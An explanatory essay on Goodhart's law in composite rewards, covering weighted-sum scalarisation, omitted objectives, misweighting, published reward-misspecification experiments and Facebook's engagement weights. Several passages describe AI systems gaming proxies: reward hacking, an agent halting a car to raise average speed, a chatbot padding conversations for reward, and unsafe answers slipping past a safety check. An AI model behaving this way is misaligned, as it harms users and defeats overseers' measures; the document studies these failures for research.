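# Goodhart's law in composite rewards: what deployed AI systems lose when several goals become one number

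## What a composite reward is and how it can mislead

A composite reward is one number that engineers compute from several measures of an AI system's performance, such as how long people use it, what it costs to run, how often it fails and how often it does something unsafe. The engineers then train or tune the system to raise that number, or have the system sort its options by it. The number is usually a weighted sum, which means that engineers multiply each measure by a weight and add the results. A bigger weight makes a measure count for more. Turning several measures into one number is called scalarisation, and doing so with a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation.

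People combine several measures into a composite reward because training and sorting both require comparing outcomes. When one outcome does better on three measures and worse on two, the separate scores don't determine which ranks higher, but a single number does. That number can also rise while something users or operators care about gets worse, and the people watching it then see only an improvement.

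### Policies, rewards and proxies

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for them and shifts towards the actions that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, introduces it with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. Its reward, the score it receives, is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature it reads. After enough trial and error, the policy might be "heater on below 70, otherwise off".

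Even a thermostat's reward differs from what the household wants, which is to be comfortable without a large fuel bill. Both are objectives, things the operator or user wants whether or not anyone measures them. The temperature reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for comfort. The reward does not include the fuel bill.

With a chatbot the gap is wider, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers instead ask human labellers to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the labellers will prefer. The policy is the language model, an action is a whole answer, and the reward is the reward model's score for that answer. Lambert describes the resulting gains as "entirely governed by a proxy objective". The developers are relying on labellers' preferences in a controlled setting to match what users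 will want later.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reducing truthfulness, tone and safety to a single score as compression. Very different answers can then get the same score; the paper's example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument. In this sense, a reward model is a composite reward whose weights nobody wrote down. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a system raises its reward in a way that lowers what the designers meant the reward to measure.

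### Training rewards and ranking scores

Feeds, shops and advertising systems often use the composite number when they decide the order of items on the screen. Separate models predict what a user will do with each candidate item, and a formula combines the predictions into a ranking score. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) gives a typical formula for product search. It multiplies the predicted chances that a shopper will click, add to cart and buy, and a score for how well the product matches the query, each by its own weight. The weights sum to one, so more weight on relevance means less on clicks or sales. The engineers tuned the weights with offline tests and live trials.

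A training reward changes the system's parameters during learning, and the resulting behaviour persists in deployment, when perhaps nobody is computing the reward any more. A ranking score changes no parameters. The system computes it afresh for every request, so engineers can alter a weight and see a different order almost at once, which makes a bad weight much easier to undo in a ranking formula than in a training reward. Training selects among the behaviours a policy could adopt and ranking selects among the available items, but both keep whatever scores highest, even if it does so for the wrong reason.

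*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest ranks ads by a score that adds estimated revenue to "estimated user value". Revenue is typically the advertiser's bid times the chance of the action the advertiser is paying for. User value is a weighted sum of the chances that the user clicks, stays on the advertiser's page for more than 30 seconds, or buys. Traditionally a leadership team sets such weights by hand, and Pinterest's formula has more than ten settings. The researchers instead trained a reinforcement learning policy to pick the weights for each ad request. The policy's reward was also revenue plus user value, so the system uses one composite to rank ads and another to train the policy that sets the ranking weights.

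### Goodhart's law

Central bankers ran into this problem well before engineers did. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen.

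The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to a paper by Goodhart in the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. He wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

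The word "law" overstates Goodhart's original remark, which he calls a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He has since treated it more formally. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models what happens when algorithms allocate things like consumer credit and manipulating the data has a cost.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they separate four ways it can happen:

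- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, and fewer good ones than the heights suggested.
- *Extremal.* The relationship held over the ordinary range, and optimisation pushes the system outside that range. A wind gauge that reads too low in a gale is one example.
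- *Causal.* Someone acts on the measure directly. A teacher who changes the grades has not taught anybody anything.
- *Adversarial.* Other people with goals of their own respond to the measure, like the (possibly legendary) cobra breeders of colonial India who collected a bounty on dead cobras.

Regressional Goodhart never goes away entirely, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, rates it the easiest kind to overcome because a statistician can estimate the noise and discount for it. The survey treats extremal failures as more worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single measure throughout and say only that several measures together follow similar dynamics.

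A system that over-optimises gets better at raising the proxy even on new cases, unlike one that overfits, which memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. According to Lambert, the true objective usually improves along with the proxy for a while, then declines as the proxy keeps climbing. A short trial may therefore show only the improvement.

### An invented support assistant

Take a chatbot that answers customers' questions for a company. The company and all the figures are invented. Its engineers score each candidate policy with

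R = S − 0.5C − 2V − 3F − 10H

where S is the average session length in minutes divided by 10, and C is the average cost of a session in cents divided by 10. V is the share of requests that miss the service target, meaning a promised level of performance such as an answer within two seconds. F is the share of requests that fail, and H is the share of sessions that a safety check flags as unsafe. The engineers have two policies to choose between.

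| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | +1.00 | +1.30 |
| Cost | 2 cents | 2.6 cents | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Late requests | 2% | 2% | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Failed requests | 1% | 1% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Flagged sessions | 0.1% | 0.4% | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| **R** | | | **0.82** | **1.06** |

Policy B wins by a wide margin even though it has four times as many flagged sessions and safety has the largest weight in the formula, ten times that of session length. The weights and the units together determine the exchange rate between measures, which is how much of one makes up for a given loss in another.

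One extra minute of average session length raises S, and therefore R, by 0.1. One extra percentage point of flagged sessions raises H by 0.01, which lowers R by 0.1 because H has a weight of 10. The two changes cancel out. If Policy A's average session length rose to 11 minutes at the same cost while its flagged share rose from 0.1% to 1.1%, R would still be 0.82, even though eleven times as many sessions were flagged.

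At these weights, one flagged session cancels the reward from 100 minutes of conversation. Over a million sessions, Policy B produces three million extra minutes and 3,000 extra flagged sessions, or 1,000 extra minutes per extra flagged session. Only 100 are needed to offset the penalty, so Policy B gets the higher reward.

A would win only if the safety weight were above 90, and the engineers set it to 10. B gains 0.30 over A on session length and loses 0.03 on cost, so it leads by 0.27 before safety is counted. B's flagged share is 0.003 higher, so a safety weight of w reduces its lead by 0.003w, which is more than 0.27 only when w exceeds 90.

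They could have reached a very different result by accident. If they had entered flagged sessions as a percentage (0.1 and 0.4) instead of a share (0.001 and 0.004), the same weight of 10 would have given A a score of −0.17 and B −2.90. A reader who sees only "safety: 10" can't tell which of these systems the company runs.

### Three faults

Now suppose somebody measures two things that R has no term for: the share of customers who actually got their problem solved, and the cost of each solved problem. The share fell from 80% under Policy A to 65% under Policy B, and the cost rose from 2.5 cents to 4 cents.

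This is an **omitted objective**. No setting of the existing weights makes R respond to solved problems directly, because there is nothing to multiply. Adding a term for the share of problems solved would do it, and any weight above 1.6 on that term would put A ahead even with the safety weight left at 10. (Formal results, which need their own treatment, give conditions under which optimisation will run an omitted objective down.)

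In a live experiment at Pinterest, Yang and colleagues tested a policy that set the weights in the ad-ranking formula. When its reward included both revenue and user value, the policy raised the click rate by 9.71% and the conversion rate by 1.26%, compared with hand-set weights on the same segment of traffic. When they removed user value from the reward, revenue was 0.23% above the hand-set baseline, but the click rate was 0.74% below it, the rate of clicks lasting more than 30 seconds was 3.81% below, and the conversion rate was 6.29% below. The formula still had terms for clicks and purchases, but the policy was no longer rewarded for giving them weight. Clicks are only a proxy for what users get out of an advertisement, so the experiment doesn't measure how much users lost.

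**Misweighting** means giving the right objectives the wrong relative importance in the reward. R includes safety, but treats one flagged session as equivalent to 100 minutes. Whether that weight is wrong depends on what the company's managers would accept. If they would agree to the trade when it was stated explicitly, B is the policy they want. Most would presumably refuse, and some would reject any exchange rate and ask for a fixed limit instead. Pinterest faces the same difficulty. When another version of its reward gave clicks the same weights in every type of advertising campaign, the click rate rose by 11.0% and revenue fell by 1.29%. The experiment measured that trade-off precisely, but Pinterest still has to judge whether the extra clicks are worth the lost revenue.

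The remaining fault is that **a measure can rise without serving its objective**. The engineers put session length into R because customers who find the assistant useful tend to keep talking to it, but customers who are getting nowhere also keep talking. A policy that asks needless questions or gives half an answer at a time gets the same credit per minute as one that works through a hard problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as a mixture, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn reward in the training data, and α is the share of the reward that is sound. In a small worked example in the paper, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

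Changing the weights is a poor fix for this. Lowering the weight on session length weakens the incentive to stall, but also the incentive to be worth talking to. H counts only the sessions that the safety check flags, so raising its weight increases what a policy gains by giving unsafe answers in a form the check misses.

Rates can also shift for reasons that have little to do with their objective. *DCEO* (2026), a study of shopping search, reports that adding a predicted action to a ranking formula raises the rate of that action. It still rejects daily counts and daily rates as measures of long-term value, because both depend on how many items people see, which the ranking itself changes. In the support example, a customer whose problem is still unsolved may come back for a second, harmless session. The extra session raises the total and so lowers the flagged share, even though the number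 of flagged sessions is the same.

Fixing one of these faults leaves the others in place. Raising the safety weight to 100 puts A ahead of B, 0.73 to 0.70. But with the same weights, a third policy that solves only half of all problems scores 1.27, more than either. Its sessions last 16 minutes and cost 3.2 cents, and its late, failed and flagged shares are the same as A's.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) contains the nearest published match to this three-way split. Pan and colleagues trained systems in simulations on nine deliberately faulty rewards, then scored them on the true one. They use "misweighting" in the same sense as here. In their "ontological" faults, the faulty and true rewards use different quantities to capture the same concept. They also class as ontological a pandemic policy whose reward ignored political cost, which here would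 count as an omitted objective. "Scope" faults measure the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed on highways only.

In one example of an ontological fault, the reward for controlling cars merging onto a highway measured average speed instead of commute time. Small models learned to merge the car they controlled into traffic. Larger models stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway moving and raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car got nowhere and the average commute became longer.

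According to the paper's summary, only one of the four misweighted rewards lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five faulty rewards. Nine simulations are too few to show that misweighting is the milder fault. The proxy and true rewards correlated strongly in most cases, including some that went wrong. In an Atari game where the plane should fly smoothly, one misweighted reward tracked the true reward well early in training, but the true reward fell with more training steps.

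## Why optimising a partial sum uses up what it leaves out

The objectives in a composite reward often compete with those left out for the same limited resource, such as users' attention, computing time or space on a screen. A system that gets no reward for an objective can then increase its total by moving resources away from that objective. Leaving an objective out is harmless if the system can raise the reward without affecting it.

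### A model of shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. A second function, C(s), represents the limit on resources, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

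The person gives the system a reward that depends on only J of the L attributes. The system then changes the world step by step, raising the reward towards its maximum, or without end if it has no maximum.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and get a higher reward, so the state would not be final. The proof holds for any continuous reward that increases with each attribute it includes, whatever the weights.

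Ending at the floor may be tolerable, if the floor is high. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every utility level u, take the set of states that are possible and at least that good:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The set must be compact, which here means that every attribute stays within finite bounds as long as the state is both possible and good enough. If this holds for every u, then optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. The theorem also establishes that if the condition fails, a system can maximise some incomplete reward without that guaranteed loss of utility.

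Here is an invented example with two attributes, engagement (x) and well-being (y). Zero is an arbitrary reference level, so both can be negative. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 4, and utility is

U = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Each extra unit of an attribute adds half as much utility as the unit before it, and each further unit lost reduces utility by twice as much as the last. The reward counts only one attribute, x.

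| Engagement (rewarded) | Well-being (left out) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The reward climbs steadily throughout, but utility rises only on the first step, then falls, slowly at first and then very fast. The loss is modest if well-being can't drop below 0, because the system stops at a utility of 0.94, but disastrous if well-being can drop to −4.

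If the utility function is instead U = x + y, every way of splitting the four units is equally good, so the system can trade away well-being forever while utility stays at 4. The set of good, possible states is then an unbounded strip, so the compactness condition fails.

Diminishing returns separate the two versions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources used to add it. Their condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, as long as U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and the resources needed for an extra unit never fall close to zero. Diminishing returns are common, so that part of the model is easy to accept, but the assumption that there is no lower limit is harder to accept for a product whose users can leave.

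In the paper's own example, a content recommender, the loss is milder than in the theorem. The recommender has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being). Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only the first two attributes and none can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and none of the others. Utility falls to 14.1, a serious but bounded loss. If attributes can go below zero, the example no longer fits the model, because an attribute's square grows as the attribute becomes more negative.

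### The remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to make the system keep every attribute missing from the reward at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a gain in utility. But the system must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult. The remedy can also leave the system unable to increase the reward. In the two-attribute example, a system that starts at (1, 3) and must keep well-being at 3 has no spare resources to raise engagement.

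The other remedy is for the person to step in at regular intervals and change the reward or switch the system off. With no further assumptions, the safest plan is to switch it off immediately, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an attribute missing from the reward for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which takes from missing attributes only what it puts into rewarded ones. The person can then reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, let the system make a small change, and choose again. Each round improves utility until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal. In the example, the person would reward engagement at (1, 3) and stop the system at (2, 2).

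Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, at least when U is concave and C is convex. But the person has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those missing from the reward, and has to learn this from something other than the reward. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not obstruct the person's changes to the reward.

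It is an open question how much practical danger the model implies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites it among scenarios that may or may not be easy to avoid, and separately derives conditions under which a fixed objective becomes catastrophic when a sufficiently capable system pursues it.

### Workers paid for some of their tasks

Economists had studied the same problem in people thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

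In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Pay is a fixed wage plus a commission on measured performance. The best commission is a fraction whose numerator is

B₁ − B₂ × (K₁₂ / K₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. K₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other, and K₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. (The denominator lowers the commission further when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.)

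If the two tasks don't affect each other, K₁₂ is zero and the employer can set the commission by the measured task alone. If they compete for the worker's time, K₁₂ is positive and the commission should be lower. The commission should be zero when both tasks are equally valuable and K₁₂ equals K₂₂. If the tasks help each other, K₁₂ is negative and a higher commission is justified. So before weakening incentives because of an unmeasured task, a designer has to find out whether it competes with the measured ones.

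Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case where any bonus is a mistake. A client can measure a builder's punctuality but not their care over details, and the job is worthless without some care. For a flat fee, the builder will happily do a certain amount of work and divide it however the client asks. Any bonus for punctuality would shift all of the builder's effort to punctuality, so the client does best to pay only the flat fee.

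Holmstrom and Milgrom found pay arrangements that are consistent with their theory, though these don't rule out other explanations. Fast-food chains took at most 10% of sales from franchisees, who benefit if their restaurant gains value, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Besides weaker incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and restricting competing activities instead of offering stronger incentives for the desired work.

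A flat fee works because the builder would do something useful anyway. An AI system would do so only if earlier training had made it willing. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model by assuming that behaviour depends on the reward with weight λ and on the operator's real goals with weight 1 − λ. Unmeasured qualities then affect behaviour only through the operator's goals, so the system gives them less effort than the operator would want.

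Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, the reward counts two of them at half their true value and omits the third, λ is one half, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split gives each quality a third of the effort, but the system gives 41% to each measured quality and 18% to the unmeasured one. This example also contradicts the paper's rule that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value. When total effort is fixed, the split depends only on the relative weights, so a measured quality gets too little only if its weight is low compared with the others.

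Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as a system gets more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. That conclusion depends on their assumption that every quality needs its own separately funded check, but a single test of the finished work might catch many bad interactions.

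### Rewarding a step on the way

A reward can also go wrong by including something that people value only for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an agent that moves among three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state, and a large amount M in the terminal state, which is the actual goal. The agent must pass through the instrumental state to reach the goal, and then it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε.

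Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one in each of the others, and earns 999 every 102 steps, or 9.8 per step. Suppose the designer's reward mistakenly gives 50 for being in the instrumental state, a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Staying there forever earns 50 per step, while continuing to the goal earns 1,050 every 102 steps, or 10.3 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

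Even 10, or 1% of M, would have been enough to keep it there. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in this three-state world, if the reward includes any fixed share, however small, of a state's value as a route to the goal, the agent gets stuck once M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect the same problem wherever the goal is rarely reachable and a useful but unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat.

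Session length is an example. A customer who is still talking to a support chatbot may be getting closer to a solution, but the solution ends the conversation, and the customer may not need help again for weeks. Suppose the chatbot's reward is 10 for solving a problem and 1 for each minute of conversation. It earns 15 for solving the problem in five minutes, but 25 for dragging the conversation out to 25 minutes, even if the customer then gives up.

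Rewards learned from human choices are prone to this because people judge unfinished work partly by where it seems to be heading. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers trained on a learned reward, which climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Their proof covers only the three-state world, and they say their exact definition of mixing means with ends is probably too strict for real settings. Rewarding progress can also be safe. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a method that rewards each advance and penalises each retreat, so standing still or going in circles gains no reward and the best policy doesn't change.

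### The 2022 experiments

Pan and colleagues also used their nine faulty rewards to study the effects of such faults as agents become more capable. The experiments are a few years old, and the agents were small neural networks controlling simulations, not language models. For each reward, the researchers trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

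| Simulation and true goal | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
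| Covid policy: health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Covid policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari *Riverraid*: points and smooth flying | Gives smooth flying too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari *Riverraid* | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose: cost to the patient | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

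In the Covid simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. It kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on everything its reward included. But it imposed them before the public could see signs of an outbreak, which Pan and colleagues counted as politically damaging. The network improved the two included objectives by making the omitted one worse, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

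Whether the glucose result counts as a failure depends on whose goal is treated as the true one. Larger networks did more to prevent dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Many doctors would call that a success, though a patient who can't afford the insulin would call it a failure.

The "no" entries for misweighting should be read with some caution. In a separate part of the study, one of the researchers labelled traffic policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. The researcher labelled 7 of 10 policies problematic for one misweighted traffic reward and 9 of 12 for the other, although the summary of results lists one of those rewards as harmless.

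That part of the study tested whether software could flag bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and random guessing would score 50%.

Later researchers have used these simulations mainly to test repairs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. Among typical drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Training then moves the system away from ordinary behaviour, and the proxy stops tracking the goal. They penalised the system for reaching situations that an ordinary policy rarely would, and this improved the true reward in all of their environments.

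Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the faulty reward and learn a correction to it. Their method asks people to compare the trained system's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, then lowers the reward for the behaviour they disliked. It needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Both repairs need a reasonable policy to compare against. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses the traffic and pandemic simulations.

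### What a weighted sum cannot select

A weighted sum can fail to give the highest score to the outcome its designers want, even if it includes every objective and measures each one perfectly. Take three outcomes scored on two objectives: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights gives the balanced outcome the highest score. If the balanced outcome were (0.55, 0.55), it would score highest for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

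None of the three outcomes beats another on both objectives, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another. The balanced outcome loses because it lies below the straight line between the other two, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). A weighted sum can reach the whole front if the achievable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, one with no dents. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) gives this condition and cites evidence that some structural design problems don't meet it.

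Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the effect in a game where a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or a larger one further away. The Pareto front has ten points, each a different trade-off between the treasure's size and its distance. Training with eleven pairs of weights found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the most distant. An algorithm that keeps the objectives separate while it learns found nine of the ten.

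The gap matters less if a system can alternate. Choosing (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced outcome on both goals. In the class of problems that Marklund and colleagues study, randomised policies close the gap in this way, so a weighted sum of long-run averages can capture every trade-off worth having. But an average may hide what people care about. A chatbot that is helpful but unsafe in half its conversations, and safe but useless in the rest, has the same averages as one that is moderately helpful and moderately safe in every conversation.

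The gap also doesn't matter when the objectives hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds AI agents, reports a test in which the last round of optimisation produced one design that was best on both objectives. That design would have the highest weighted sum under any positive weights.

A different single-number formula can also solve the problem. If the score is the lower of the two values, the outcomes get 0, 0 and 0.45, and the balanced one wins. Chebyshev scalarisation generalises this by picking the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the largest shortfalls before weighting are 1, 1 and 0.55, so the balanced outcome wins again. In *SURF* (2026), linear weights reached only the two ends of each of two curved fronts, while Chebyshev weights reached 16 different points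 on each. The limitation therefore comes from the weighted sum, not from scalarisation in general. However, a nonlinear formula does not protect an objective it leaves out, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also cover nonlinear rewards that rise with each attribute they include.

Nonlinear formulas also have drawbacks. The ideal point is often unknown in reinforcement learning, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) describes estimating it during training. The Chebyshev formula also has sharp corners, which slow down the gradient methods that train neural networks, according to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025). Shah and Jeewa's submarine found only three of the ten points with the Chebyshev formula, and in their second game linear weights found more trade-offs than Chebyshev ones. The choice of formula depends on the shape of the front, which designers often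 don't know in advance. *Divide and Learn* (2026) uses a plain weighted sum for standard routing and packing problems, and switches to Chebyshev for designing hardware and software together, where the front is expected to have dents.

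## Facebook's points for comments and emoji reactions

In 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed by a weighted sum of user interactions, and within a year its researchers were warning that the sum rewarded the wrong posts. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and reporters found in them how many points the company had assigned to each like, comment and emoji. The documents describe the feed from 2017 to 2020.

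### A measure built in a little over a month

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people's posts about their own lives had been declining for years. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report, quote a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that the company's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem, and they feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

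In November 2017 the News Feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and had a little over a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. According to Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, which may differ from what they find meaningful.

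These were the points at launch:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook multiplied the points for each interaction by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment was worth 30 points before this step, so it still earned 9 between strangers. Hagey and Horwitz also give 30 points for an event reply, but Metz's figure of 15 is probably right because it comes from the internal note that set the launch weights.

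Some of the survey's findings fit these weights poorly. People said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers but not a thirtyfold range between a like and a comment. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few added words earned the maximum. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the internal note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

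Facebook publicly presented the change as a way to improve people's well-being. Its *Hard Questions* (2017), published a month before the launch, argued that health and happiness depend heavily on the strength of people's relationships. Announcing the new ranking in January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. According to the internal documents, Facebook also wanted to reverse the fall in comments and posting.

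### How the points ordered the feed

Facebook applied the points to predicted interactions, as other ranking formulas do. In the company's announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the software could use more than 10,000 signals to make these predictions, and that a post's final score also included other factors, some of them negative.

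An invented and much simplified example shows what the weights did. Each percentage is the predicted chance that one user will respond in that way.

| Response | Points | Friend's holiday photo | Crime story a friend shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30%, worth 0.30 | 5%, worth 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4%, worth 0.20 | 6%, worth 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2%, worth 0.60 | 5%, worth 1.50 |
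| **Total** | | **1.10** | **1.85** |

The crime story ranks first although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. Most of the story's score comes from comments, and the formula gives a comment 30 points whether it is an insult or a message of congratulations. Even if every emoji reaction to the story were angry and Facebook gave angry reactions no points, the story would still score 1.55.

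Before launch, at least one employee asked on an internal message board whether a fivefold weight on reactions would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to a news report carried by Canal Meio. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while one about a political fight would get angry faces and so be shown more widely. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that the company was already working against "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into responding.

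Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Those people might not know the post's author, although the system's stated aim was to bring friends and family closer.

Facebook tried to hold back posts it judged harmful by cutting their scores, for instance by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to top anyone's feed. An employee called it a "scary thought" that "civic demotions" were not working.

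### Publishers and parties change what they post

The formula also changed the supply of posts. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while BuzzFeed's pieces on animals and self-care did poorly. One post listing things that white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

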